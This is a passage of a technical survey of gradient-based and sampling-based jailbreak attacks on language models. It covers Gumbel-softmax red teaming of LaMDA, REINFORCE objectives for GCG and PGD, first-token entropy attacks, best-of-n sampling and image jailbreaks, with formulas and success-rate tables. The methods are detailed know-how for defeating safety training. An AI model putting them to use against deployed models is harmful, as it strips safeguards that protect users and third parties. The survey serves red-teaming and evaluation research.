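Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives about −0.59, −0.20 and −1.91, so ordinary sampling would choose B. The Gumbel-softmax gives weights of about 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.02, 0.98 and almost zero at a temperature of 0.1. If the embeddings are 2, 5 and −1, as in the earlier example, the network receives about 4.94 at the lower temperature, compared with 5 for a real B.

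The mixture then changes smoothly with the probabilities. If a change to the prompt makes B slightly more likely, the 4.94 rises slightly, and the classifier's rating of how unsafe the response is can rise too. Wichers and colleagues fed each mixture back into the model to generate the next one, then gave the whole sequence to the classifier. They also used mixtures for the tokens of the prompt. This let them trace the gradient from the classifier's rating, through every step of the response, back to the prompt. At the end, they replaced each mixture in the prompt with its most likely token.

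A high temperature makes the gradient smoother, but the model and the classifier then process blends of tokens that never occur in real text. A low temperature keeps the blends close to real tokens, but the weights hardly respond to small changes unless two tokens are nearly tied. In either case, a prompt that works with blended tokens may stop working with ordinary ones.

Wichers and colleagues attacked a small version of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, and checked the results with a separate, larger classifier. The classifier inside the attack rated 71% of the prompts as successful, but the separate one confirmed only 33%, and 12% when given the response without the prompt. Some prompts were so offensive that they triggered the first classifier even though the response was harmless.

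Hiding the prompt from the classifier during the attack largely solved this problem. The separate classifier, again given only the responses, then classified 57% of prompts as successful. This fix has a drawback for jailbreaks, because the rating has to take the request into account. Another version left the prompt visible but added a term that favoured realistic prompts, and reached 62% on the same test. Some versions also drifted into German, perhaps because the classifier was less reliable in that language.

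The method also fixes the length of the response. In the main experiments, the attack generated only four tokens, which is enough for a slur but not for instructions. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that this probably misses harms that appear only in longer responses. The search also started without a request, so it looked for any prompt that produced unsafe text rather than a way to get a particular request answered. On a version of LaMDA with extra safety training, the basic attack succeeded with about 20% of prompts, while the version that hid the prompt succeeded with at most 5% on any measure.

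The table compares what each method still fixes before the search begins.

| Method | Response text fixed in advance | Other choices fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, Zou and colleagues | One affirmative opening | None in the objective |
| Guiding not Forcing, Yang and colleagues | One opening, also stated in the prompt | How many of its tokens count towards the loss |
| Don't Say No, Zhou and colleagues | One affirmative opening | A list of refusal phrases to penalise |
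| AdvPrefix, Zhu and colleagues | One or more openings chosen for the model and request | The judge that helps choose them |
| Refusal-direction objectives | None, unless the attack adds an opening | The direction that stands for refusal |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack, Xiu and colleagues | None | The scoring model and its threshold for harm |
| Gradient-Based Red Teaming, Wichers and colleagues | None | The safety classifier and the length of the response |

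## February 2025: optimising the expected harm of sampled responses

To use a classifier's rating, Wichers and colleagues needed to pass its gradient back through a blended response. In February 2025, Geisler and colleagues published an attack that needs no gradient from the classifier. The target model writes ordinary responses, and a scoring model rates each one for harm. The attack then uses the ratings to change the prompt so that the responses rated more harmful become more likely and the others less likely.

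The attack uses REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the rating a reward. Developers normally use REINFORCE to change a model's weights, but the attack uses it to change the prompt while the weights stay fixed.

### Why the average rating is a probability

The attack maximises the average rating of the model's responses to a prompt x:

J(x) = Σ P(y | x) × h(y), summed over all responses y

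If the scoring model is calibrated, h(y) equals P(harmful | y), and each term in the sum is the probability that the model writes y and that y is harmful. Adding the terms covers every way of getting a harmful response:

J(x) = Σ P(y | x) × P(harmful | y) = P(harmful | x)

Suppose a model gives one of three responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scoring model rates them 0, 0.5 and 1. The probability-weighted average rating is 0.35, so if the ratings are calibrated, the prompt produces a harmful response 35% of the time.

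Geisler and colleagues assume calibration. Their scoring model is the HarmBench judge, which answers "yes" if a response carries out the requested behaviour. They turned its answer into a number by comparing the probability of "yes", p, with the probability of the most likely other answer, q:

h(y) = p / (p + q)

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the rating is 0.75. A rating above 0.5 means that the judge would answer "yes", but the formula doesn't guarantee that three in four responses rated 0.75 are harmful. In practice, the ratings were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so their average is close to the share of responses that the judge would count as harmful. How well that matches the true share depends on the judge's accuracy.

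The judge receives the original request without the suffix, so an attack gains nothing by steering the model towards unsafe text on another subject, as long as the judge detects the change of subject.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

Because the judge never sees the suffix, h(y) stays the same when the suffix changes. Only the probabilities of the responses move, so the gradient of the objective is:

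∇J(x) = Σ h(y) × ∇P(y | x)

No computer can add this up over all responses. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P / P, which means that ∇P = P × ∇log P. Substituting this gives:

∇J(x) = Σ P(y | x) × h(y) × ∇log P(y | x)

The right-hand side is now an average over the model's own responses, and a program can estimate an average from a sample. With K sampled responses, the estimate is:

∇J(x) ≈ (1/K) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) × ∇log P(yᵢ | x)

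Each ∇log P(yᵢ | x) is the same kind of gradient that a target-string attack computes, with a sampled response in place of the fixed opening. The attack multiplies this gradient by the response's rating but never differentiates the rating, so the rating's sudden jumps, which block a direct gradient, are not a problem.

An estimate from a few samples is noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a number b, called a baseline, from every rating. This leaves the average of the estimate unchanged because ∇log P averages to zero over the model's responses. The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The lecture notes for Stanford's machine learning course CS229 use the zero average of ∇log P for the same purpose.

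Geisler and colleagues took their baseline from Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*: for each response, it is the mean rating of the other responses in the sample. The weight of response i is then:

wᵢ = h(yᵢ) − (sum of the other ratings) / (K − 1)

Each response's baseline excludes its own rating, because the argument that the average does not change requires a baseline that is independent of the response. *Back to Basics* (2024), which uses this estimator to train language models on human feedback, describes the mean rating of the other responses as an unbiased estimate of the expected reward for the prompt. A positive weight therefore means that a response was rated higher than expected.

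For four responses with ratings of 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.2, the weights are:

| Response | Rating | Mean of the other three | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.13 |

The attack changes the suffix to make A more likely and B, C and D less likely, and it pushes hardest against C. It makes D less likely despite its rating of 0.2 because the other responses have a higher average rating. If the sample contained only B, C and D, the mean rating of the other two would be 0.05 and D would receive a positive weight of 0.15. Without a baseline, the weights would equal the ratings, so the attack would also try to make B and D more likely, and C would have no influence.

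When all the ratings are equal, as with four refusals rated 0 or four harmful answers rated 1, every weight is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Geisler and colleagues therefore add 0.1 to the sum of the other ratings and divide by K instead of K − 1, as if every sample contained one more response rated 0.1. The four refusals then get weights of −0.025 each, so the attack tries to make them less likely, while the four harmful answers get +0.225 each, so it tries to make them more likely. In the example above, the weights change only slightly, to about +0.80, −0.20, −0.33 and −0.08.

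### What makes the objective consistent

An objective is consistent if improving it always makes the attack stronger. Geisler and colleagues take this requirement from Tramer and colleagues' work on testing defended classifiers. The average rating is consistent if the scoring model is calibrated, because the average is then the probability that the attack succeeds. The affirmative-opening objective is not consistent, because a suffix can make the opening more likely while making a harmful answer less likely.

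The difference affects what an auditor can learn from a failed attack. If the objective is inconsistent, the attack may have failed because the model is robust or because the search went in the wrong direction, and a better optimiser does not help the auditor tell which. With a consistent objective, a better search can only bring the auditor closer to the model's true weakness, at least as measured by the scoring model.

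The target-string attack is a special case of the new method. Suppose the program always returns the fixed opening t instead of sampling, and gives it a reward of 1. There are no other responses to average, so the baseline is zero and the estimate reduces to ∇log P(t | x), the gradient GCG uses. A target-string attack therefore estimates the average rating from a single response that the model may never write, and gives that response the maximum rating whatever the model would write next.

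The guarantee of consistency applies to the exact average, or to an estimate from a very large number of samples. The loss that the attack actually computes is:

L(x) = −Σᵢ wᵢ × log P(yᵢ | x)

Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that this loss is not strictly consistent. For example, without the baseline adjustment, it is zero both when every response is a refusal and when every response is harmful. Comparing its values across rounds is therefore unreliable. The problem is smaller within a round, because the attack holds the responses and weights fixed while it compares candidate prompts.

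### An affirmative opening as the seed

A safety-trained model refuses almost every time at the start of an attack. A handful of samples will then contain only refusals, and the attack learns what to move away from but not what to move towards. Drawing enough samples to find a rare harmful one would be expensive. Geisler and colleagues instead build each round's sample from up to four responses:

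- a seed, normally the affirmative opening, which the model continues if it is short
- a response sampled at random from the model
- the model's greedy response
- a harmful response that the model gave earlier in the attack, once there is one

The seed makes the method more targeted than its formula suggests. The attack gives the opening a rating of at least 0.5 even if the judge rates it 0, so the first rounds push the model towards "Sure, here is" much as GCG would. The seed also biases the estimate, because the sample is no longer a fair draw from the model's responses. Geisler and colleagues thought they could correct most of this bias but left it in because the simpler version worked well.

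The table uses invented ratings to show how the seed's influence can change during an attack. It uses the adjusted baseline and assumes ratings of 0.5 for the seed, 0 for refusals and 0.9 for harmful responses.

| Response | Weight while the model only refuses | Weight after one harmful response | Weight once all the model's responses are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | +0.47 | +0.25 | −0.20 |
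| Greedy response | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.30 |
| Random response | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.30 |
| Stored harmful response | none yet | +0.75 | +0.30 |

Once the model has written one harmful response, that response gets more weight than the seed. Later, when the seed's rating falls below average, the attack starts to discourage it.

In a randomly chosen run on Llama 3, one of the randomly sampled responses was harmful in round 7, and the attack stored it. The greedy response became harmful in round 17, after which the sampled responses also became more harmful on average. The affirmative opening grew more likely over the first rounds, then less likely once the greedy response was harmful. The attack succeeded without this opening ever becoming very likely.

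In the full attack, the judge also rates shortened versions of each response, because a rating of almost exactly 0 or 1 gives little information about whether a response is getting closer to harmful. Early tokens count for more in the loss than later ones. If two responses start with the same words and then diverge, the shared words get the higher of the two ratings. Otherwise a refusal could lower the rating of an opening it shares with a harmful answer, and Geisler and colleagues did see models refuse in their first sentences and then answer anyway.

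### Results with GCG and projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues tested the objective on the 200 standard behaviours in HarmBench, which exclude those about copyright or with added context. They used it in two existing attacks, GCG and their own projected gradient descent (PGD), and kept each attack's other settings the same. They measured success rates using HarmBench's procedure, which counts only greedy responses.

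| Model | GCG, affirmative opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, affirmative opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective raised the success rate in all ten comparisons, and it also helped against a version of Llama 3 with an added defence called circuit breakers. On Llama 3 without that defence, GCG succeeded on 146 of the 200 requests with the new objective and on 70 with the standard one. An auditor who ran only the standard attack would therefore have found about half as many successful jailbreaks.

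The gain was weakest for PGD on Llama 2, at ten more requests out of 200, and may be partly chance. Llama 2 still refused most requests under this attack, while GCG with the same objective succeeded on more than half. A better objective evidently does not make up for an optimiser that works poorly on a particular model. The optimiser also mattered when both attacks used the affirmative opening, since PGD succeeded on 57% of requests on Llama 3 and GCG on only 35%.

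The new objective got more computation in the comparison, because both versions of an attack ran for the same number of rounds and a REINFORCE round requires more. In the paper's timing experiment, a GCG round took 9.4 times as long on average with REINFORCE. In the slowest rounds, most of the time went to comparing candidate prompts on long responses and only a small part to the judge's ratings. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, counted arithmetic operations instead of time and estimated that a REINFORCE round needs about four times as many as a standard GCG round.

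To test whether the extra computation explained the gains, Geisler and colleagues let ordinary GCG run for ten times as many rounds on 50 of the requests. On Llama 3, the REINFORCE attacks still had the higher success rate at most running times. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that attacks kept failing when they lowered GCG's loss further.

On Llama 3, however, a better choice of opening accounts for much of the same gain. When Geisler and colleagues used AdvPrefix openings as the fixed targets for ordinary GCG, its success rate rose from 35% to 70%, just short of the 73% for REINFORCE with the standard opening as its seed. Using the AdvPrefix openings as seeds for REINFORCE raised its rate to 81%. AdvPrefix also relies on a judge to choose its openings, so both methods use information about harm that ordinary GCG does not. The result suggests that, on this model, most of the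 improvement came from using that information at all, and a smaller part from updating it during the attack.

### Which responses helped

Geisler and colleagues also added the responses to the sample one by one, using GCG on Llama 3.

| Responses in the sample | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Affirmative opening only (ordinary GCG) | 35% |
| Opening and random response | 36% |
| The same, with the opening extended by the model | 34% |
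| The same, plus a stored harmful response | 56% |
| The same, plus the greedy response (full method) | 73% |

Adding a random response did not help, which surprised the researchers. Measured only on the shorter responses that the attack itself uses, the rate fell from 29% to 22%. Random responses probably failed to help because a well-defended model nearly always refuses, so the attack moves away from one wording of a refusal while the model has many others. The large gain came from adding the stored harmful response, which gives the attack a complete answer in the model's own words as a target. Xiu and colleagues build their dynamic attack around the same step.

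The small differences in the table mean little. According to the paper, the ablations used 50 requests, which would make every success rate an even percentage. The three middle rows fit this, while the 35% and 73% match the results for all 200 requests. One request more or less would shift a middle row by two points, so the first three rows are effectively equal.

The last step, from 56% to 73%, should be read more cautiously because the final test judges the greedy response, and adding that response to the sample aims the attack directly at the test. Other parts of the method also target the test. Once the greedy response is harmful, the attack accepts a new prompt only if the greedy response stays harmful, and the score that picks the final prompt strongly favours a harmful greedy response. Geisler and colleagues write that they avoided, as far as possible, choices that help only with greedy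 evaluation, and that a harmful greedy response does not mean other responses will be harmful. Their success rates therefore do not measure the expected harm of sampled responses, which is the attack's objective. For example, a prompt that produces harmful answers in 45% of samples could count as a failure, and one that produces them in 55% as a success.

### Gradient or selection

GCG first shortlists token swaps, then chooses which altered prompt to keep. In another test on Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues varied these two steps separately. They shortlisted swaps at random, by the gradient of the affirmative loss, or by the REINFORCE gradient, and chose which prompt to keep by either the affirmative loss or the REINFORCE loss.

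Random swaps did worst under either selection rule, so the gradient carries some information. But random swaps with REINFORCE selection beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Replacing only the selection rule, while keeping the gradient of the affirmative opening, gave most of the benefit. The researchers found this the most surprising result. They suggest that GCG tests so many varied swaps in each round that a good one is usually among them, whichever gradient is used to shortlist them.

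For GCG, the derivation matters mainly because it supplies a better loss. The gradient matters less, because selecting among altered prompts requires only the probability of a few fixed responses under each prompt, which can be computed without a gradient. Geisler and colleagues expect that attacks based on random or evolutionary search could use the same objective, and some of those attacks need less than full white-box access.

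PGD relies more on the gradient. It has no pool of random swaps and changes the whole prompt by following the gradient, although it keeps the best prompt it has found. The gains of 26 and 30 percentage points on the two Gemma models therefore suggest that the REINFORCE gradient can guide a search largely by itself. The gains on the Llama models were much smaller.

### The same judge for reward and verdict

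The GCG experiments used the same HarmBench judge, based on Llama 2 13B, to rate responses during the attack and to evaluate them at the end. They did not use the held-out classifier that Mazeika and colleagues recommend. The final evaluation differed only in covering longer responses. Ordinary GCG does not use the judge during the attack, so any tendency of the judge to classify harmless text as harmful would favour REINFORCE in the comparison.

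The PGD experiments offer a partial check because they used two judges. To save memory, Geisler and colleagues rated responses during the attack with a smaller HarmBench judge, based on Mistral 7B, and kept the Llama 2 judge for the final evaluation. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the new objective raised the success rate from 66% to 96% according to the Mistral judge, but from 58% to 70% according to the Llama 2 judge on responses of the same length. More than half of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the judge used in the attack.

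This gap narrowed when the model wrote longer responses, for which the new objective raised the success rate measured by the Llama 2 judge from 56% to 82%. That judge may require a longer answer before classifying it as harmful. Length mattered even more on Llama 3, where the new objective lowered the success rate measured by the same judge from 55% to 48% on short responses but raised it from 57% to 69% on long ones.

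On the Gemma models, the gains with separate judges are about as large as those with GCG, so a shared judge probably does not explain most of the GCG results there. This is less clear for Llama 2 and Llama 3, where the gains were 5 and 12 points with separate judges, compared with 24 and 38 points for GCG with one judge. The difference could come from the judge, the optimiser or both. The two separate judges may also share some mistakes, since both come from HarmBench and do the same task.

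Geisler and colleagues checked a random sample of successful attacks and saw no systematic problem with the judge's decisions. Beyer and colleagues, several of whom work in the same Munich group, later ran the attack with StrongREJECT, a judge from a different team. They found that the attack works mainly by reducing refusals, much as ordinary GCG does.

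## July 2025: raising uncertainty at the first token

Geisler and colleagues optimised the average harm of a model's responses, but in their final test they judged only the greedy response. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when an attacker samples many responses to the same prompt. They later revised the paper for the ICLR 2026 conference as *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. The paper also proposes an objective that makes the model less certain about the first token of its response and needs neither a target string nor a scoring model.

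### What a single response hides

If each sampled response to a prompt is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n responses is harmful is:

P(at least one harmful) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, a test on one response will probably find nothing. But the chance that 50 responses are all harmless is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so at least one is harmful about 64% of the time. Repeating the test with greedy decoding would not reveal this.

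Across their experiments, Beyer and colleagues found that attacks succeeded with 16.4% of greedy responses and 14.1% of single samples, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that greedy responses are not especially safe, and that the extra risk from sampling comes from the number of attempts.

They therefore define the attacker's goal as the expected harm of the worst of n responses:

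choose x to maximise the average of max(h(y₁), …, h(yₙ)), where y₁ to yₙ are samples from the model

With n = 1, the expected maximum rating is the average rating that Geisler and colleagues maximise. With more samples, the two goals can favour different prompts. Suppose one prompt always gets a vague response rated 0.3, while another gets a refusal rated 0 in 95% of samples and a fully harmful answer rated 1 in the other 5%. The first prompt has the higher average, 0.30 against 0.05. With 50 samples, the expected maximum is still 0.30 for the first prompt but about 0.92 for the second.

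### Why robustness rankings change

The formula applies to a single prompt, whereas an attack success rate covers many requests. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to each request in 20% of samples, while model B always does so for a fifth of the requests and never for the rest. Both have a success rate of 20% with one sample per request. With 50 samples per request, A's rate is almost 100%, but B's is still 20%.

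Beyer and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked two open models with the first 100 requests in HarmBench. They used the StrongREJECT judge and counted ratings above 0.5 as harmful.

| Attack | Model | ASR with one response | ASR at 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, affirmative opening | Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| GCG, affirmative opening | Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| GCG, REINFORCE | Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 84% |
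| GCG, REINFORCE | Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 68% |

Under ordinary GCG, Gemma looks more robust than Llama when judged on one response, but less robust when judged on 50. Under REINFORCE, the two models are level with one response but 16 points apart with 50. Gemma is more likely than Llama to give an occasional harmful answer to a request it usually refuses, which a single response will seldom reveal.

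### Sampling costs less than optimising

A GCG round tests hundreds of altered prompts, while a sample is a single response from the model. Beyer and colleagues estimate that on Llama 3.1 8B, a GCG round takes about 92 times as much computation as sampling one more 256-token response, and a REINFORCE round about 392 times as much. By that estimate, fifty samples take roughly half as much computation as one GCG round, and a run of 250 GCG rounds takes as much as 23,000 samples.

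An attacker with a fixed amount of compute can stop optimising earlier and use the rest to sample more responses. Matching the harm that standard attacks achieve with one greedy response took the least compute with 100 to 200 samples. For higher levels of harm, the best number was usually close to 500, the largest tested. On Llama 3.1, adding samples let GCG reach its usual result with about 137 times less compute. The reduction was only 2.7 times for PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, partly because PAIR already collects a response in every round.

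These savings are in arithmetic operations, and an attacker saves a similar amount of time only by generating many responses at once. The formula for total compute also leaves out the judge, which has to evaluate every sample.

The researchers then drew 50 responses from the prompts at each stage of an attack to see whether the prompts themselves improved. GCG's prompts improved consistently, and PAIR's did to a lesser extent. Two other gradient-free attacks mostly failed to improve on their first prompts, so much of their success came from a good starting template or repeated attempts.

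### The entropy objective

An attacker who can draw 50 samples doesn't need a prompt that makes harmful answers the usual response. It may be enough to make the model less certain to begin with a refusal. Beyer and colleagues do this by maximising the entropy of the first token, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability:

H(x) = −Σᵥ P(v | x) log P(v | x), summed over the allowed first tokens v

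The allowed set excludes control tokens, such as the one that ends a response. Otherwise, the attack could raise the entropy by making empty responses more likely. The formula uses the probabilities of the remaining tokens, rescaled to add up to 1.

The table gives the entropy for three invented distributions over four allowed tokens.

| First token | Almost certain to refuse | Partly spread | Evenly spread |
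|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| "Here" | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| "First" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| "The" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| **Entropy** | **0.17** | **1.28** | **1.39** |

In the first distribution, "I" contributes about 0.03 to the entropy and each of the other tokens about 0.05. Most of the increase comes from moving probability away from the dominant token, and evening out the probabilities of the other tokens adds little.

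The model computes these probabilities before it generates anything, so the entropy has a usable gradient. The attack needs no target string because it does not favour any particular token, and no scoring model because there is no response to rate yet. It needs a judge only after the optimisation, to identify the harmful responses among those sampled.

Raising uncertainty at the first token should lead to harmful answers because, as Qi and colleagues found, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A different first token may therefore be enough for the model to answer in some samples.

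Suppose "I" always leads to a refusal and each of the other three tokens leads to a harmful answer 4% of the time. In the first distribution, the other tokens have a combined probability of 0.03, so 0.12% of responses are harmful and the chance of at least one harmful response in 50 samples is about 6%. In the evenly spread distribution, 3% of responses are harmful and that chance rises to 78%, though a single response would still usually be a refusal or a harmless answer.

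The objective does not measure harm. Entropy is highest when every allowed token is equally likely, but most tokens in a real vocabulary would be a poor start to any answer. A prompt that merely confused the model could also raise entropy. The objective is therefore not consistent, and the attack relies on later samples to turn uncertainty into harmful answers. It resembles an untargeted attack on an image classifier in this respect. Researchers have also used entropy in attacks through images.

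### Results on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with the affirmative opening and with the entropy objective, and compared the results after 5 and 250 rounds.

| Model and number of rounds | Affirmative, one response | Entropy, one response | Affirmative, 50 samples | Entropy, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5 rounds | 22% | 23% | 46% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 250 rounds | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
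| Gemma 3 1B, 5 rounds | 11% | 11% | 44% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 250 rounds | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |

The entropy objective's advantage is clearest early on. After 5 rounds on Llama 3.1, it succeeded on 18 more requests out of 100 than the affirmative objective when each request was sampled 50 times, though the two were almost level with one response. After 250 rounds, it led by only five requests on Llama 3.1, which could be chance, and trailed by eight on Gemma. With one response, it did worse on both models, so the usual single-response test would have made it look like a failure. The researchers suggest starting with the entropy objective and then switching to the affirmative one.

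With 50 samples on Llama 3.1, ordinary GCG has a 79% success rate here but 65% in the earlier experiment, so figures from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

Sampling without a suffix succeeded on 46% of requests on Llama 3.1 with 50 samples and 65% with 1,000. Five rounds with the affirmative opening therefore added nothing measurable at 50 samples. After five rounds and with 50 samples, the entropy objective did about as well as 1,000 samples without a suffix. If its rounds take as much computation as other GCG rounds, it needed about half as much computation as the 1,000 samples. The comparison is approximate, because other runs with 1,000 samples had success rates of 61% and 71%, depending on how random the sampling was.

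Raising the temperature to make the whole response more random did not have the same effect, and responses soon became incoherent as the temperature rose well above its normal level. The entropy objective spreads out only the first token's probability distribution and leaves the model to continue normally. Applying the objective to later tokens as well did not improve results and sometimes produced incoherent text.

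The entropy objective's harmful answers were also closer to the model's usual style. Their first words resembled the unattacked model's more than those produced by the affirmative objective did, which often led the model to recite its target. One HarmBench target string named a different kind of scam from the one in the request. The affirmative attack produced an answer that followed the mistaken target, while the entropy attack, which had no target, produced one about the requested scam. But after 250 rounds on Llama 3.1, the entropy objective left relatively more responses rated between 0.2 and 0.4, which were neither clear refusals nor fully harmful.

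### Fewer refusals, but not more harmful answers

The ratings in these attacks fell into about three groups. Refusals scored below 0.1, incomplete or irrelevant answers mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. An attack can therefore become stronger in two ways, by making refusals rarer or by making the remaining answers more harmful:

P(harmful | x) = P(no refusal | x) × P(harmful | x, no refusal)

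Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time and half of its other responses are harmful, so that 10% of all responses are harmful. If an attack cuts refusals to 40% and half of the other responses are still harmful, the share of all responses that are harmful rises to 30%.

Beyer and colleagues found that GCG worked mainly by reducing refusals. On Llama 3.1, refusals became rarer as the search continued, but the share of harmful answers among the other responses hardly changed. The same was true of Gemma 3 and a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, but not of a version of Llama 2 trained to recover from compliant openings.

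In the July 2025 version, they thought the affirmative objective was the likely cause, because it rewards only compliance. They then tested the REINFORCE attack, whose objective does depend on harm, and saw almost the same pattern. They first suspected a mismatch between judges, since the attack used the HarmBench judge and the final evaluation used StrongREJECT. But using StrongREJECT for both gave similar results, and the revised paper leaves the cause open.

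This weakens the claim that an objective based on meaning steers a model towards harm. Geisler and colleagues say their method considers the meaning of all the model's possible answers. That is true of the objective, but the search seems to raise the average mostly by removing refusals. The advantage over ordinary GCG was also modest on Llama 3.1 (5 points with one response and 3 with 50), though larger on Gemma (12 and 11 points).

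One possible reason is that even an objective that measures harm correctly may reward removing refusals most at first. In the invented example, making every non-refusal harmful would raise the total from 10% to 20%, while removing every refusal would raise it to 50%. But this doesn't explain why the remaining answers become no more harmful later, when refusals are rarer.

A result from October 2026 further supports feedback based on harm. In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a search that edits the words of a request without gradients, and varied only the score that decides which prompts to keep. On 100 requests to Llama 2 7B, the HarmBench judge counted 8% of attacks as successful when the score was the probability of an affirmative opening, and 59% when a small scoring model rated the full response.

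This does not contradict the finding about refusals. *ECHO* does not report whether the remaining answers became more harmful or refusals just became rarer. Its search also tries up to 1,000 prompts per request, and the scoring model can pick out the most harmful response among them. A score based only on the opening cannot identify that response, so some of the gap may come from selecting the best of many attempts rather than from steering the model.

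### Limits and later evidence

The main experiments used four Gemma and Llama models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters. On the two models with added defences, the entropy objective roughly matched the affirmative objective in one case and did slightly worse in the other. Beyer and colleagues also tried two attacks on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Sampling helped there too, but neither attack was GCG or used the entropy objective.

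Nearly all the results depend on the StrongREJECT judge, which has more chances to make a mistake when more responses are sampled. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful, it will report at least one false success in 50 independent refusals about 39% of the time. To check for this, two people labelled 400 responses that StrongREJECT had marked harmful. They agreed with it on 59% of the greedy responses. For sampled responses, where each was the only one in its set marked harmful, they agreed on 54%.

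Correcting for these mistakes lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 at 50 samples from 65% to only 62%, because most successful attacks produced several responses that the judge marked harmful. With one response, the table gives a corrected rate of 25%, but the stated method gives 19% (32% multiplied by 0.59). The correction at 50 samples works best if the judge's mistakes on the same request are independent, which they may not be, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the reliability of judges varies with the type of request.

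*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found that the observed success rate rises with the number of responses sampled, with most of the gain between a few samples and a moderate number. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the test only checked for refusal phrases. The figure fell to 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review. The weaker test therefore inflated the apparent gain, but repeated requests still produced many harmful answers.

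Comparing two attacks also requires giving them the same number of attempts. Published success rates are based on anything from one response to 10,000 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that repeated sampling can raise any jailbreak's success rate when one success is enough. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the attempts must also differ, since 50 copies of the same greedy response amount to a single attempt. It recommends reporting the number of distinct responses.

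Evidence on uncertainty itself is less direct. In *Furina*, Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026) rewrote harmful requests in increasingly indirect ways and sampled eight responses to each version. For AdvBench requests on Llama 2 7B, the average entropy per token rose from 0.345 for the original requests to 0.435 for the most indirect ones. The success rate rose from 1% to 42%, and the signal along the refusal direction fell from 0.68 to 0.08.

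The rewriting changed the content and context of the requests as well as the model's uncertainty, so these figures don't show that uncertainty caused the harmful answers. On Llama 3.2 3B, one step of rewriting raised the success rate from 4% to 26%, but entropy rose only from 0.547 to 0.549. *Furina* measures entropy over the whole response and does not optimise it with gradients, so it does not replicate the first-token objective.

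## 2023 to 2026: untargeted attacks through images

Many chat models are vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connecting network converts these into the same form as token embeddings, and a language model processes them together with the prompt. An attacker can therefore leave a harmful request unchanged and optimise the accompanying picture.

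Because pixel values can change in small steps, the attack can follow the gradient directly, without shortlisting and testing token swaps. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues optimised images against each of 30 open models separately, and every image jailbroke the model it was built for. This took about as many steps on models with safety training as on models without it.

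### Wrong descriptions and unsafe answers

Papers on vision-language models use "untargeted" for two kinds of attack. The first tries to make a model describe a picture incorrectly, and any wrong caption counts as a success. The second, the only one that is a jailbreak, tries to get an unsafe answer, in any wording, to a request the model would normally refuse.

An attack can make captions inaccurate while rarely making them harmful. In *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*, He, Tian and colleagues (2025) used an existing attack, XTA, to optimise images on one model, then showed them to other models. The other models' captions became nearly as inaccurate as the first model's, but fewer than 0.5% of them were harmful.

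Their own attack, which raises the model's uncertainty, spoiled at least 93% of captions on three open models. Between 30% and 39% of the captions were harmful, for instance because they described an ordinary scene as a violent one. This is a safety failure, but the figures are not jailbreak success rates because the models had no harmful request to refuse.

### Images that work on only one model

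Qi, Huang and colleagues described an early image jailbreak in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023). They optimised an image to make a fixed set of harmful sentences more likely, much as Wallace and colleagues had done with triggers for GPT-2. Cui, Li and colleagues, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), credit this work with showing that a single image could jailbreak a model on many requests. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the images also made other models' responses more toxic, but Qi, Huang and colleagues did not demonstrate full jailbreaks on those models.

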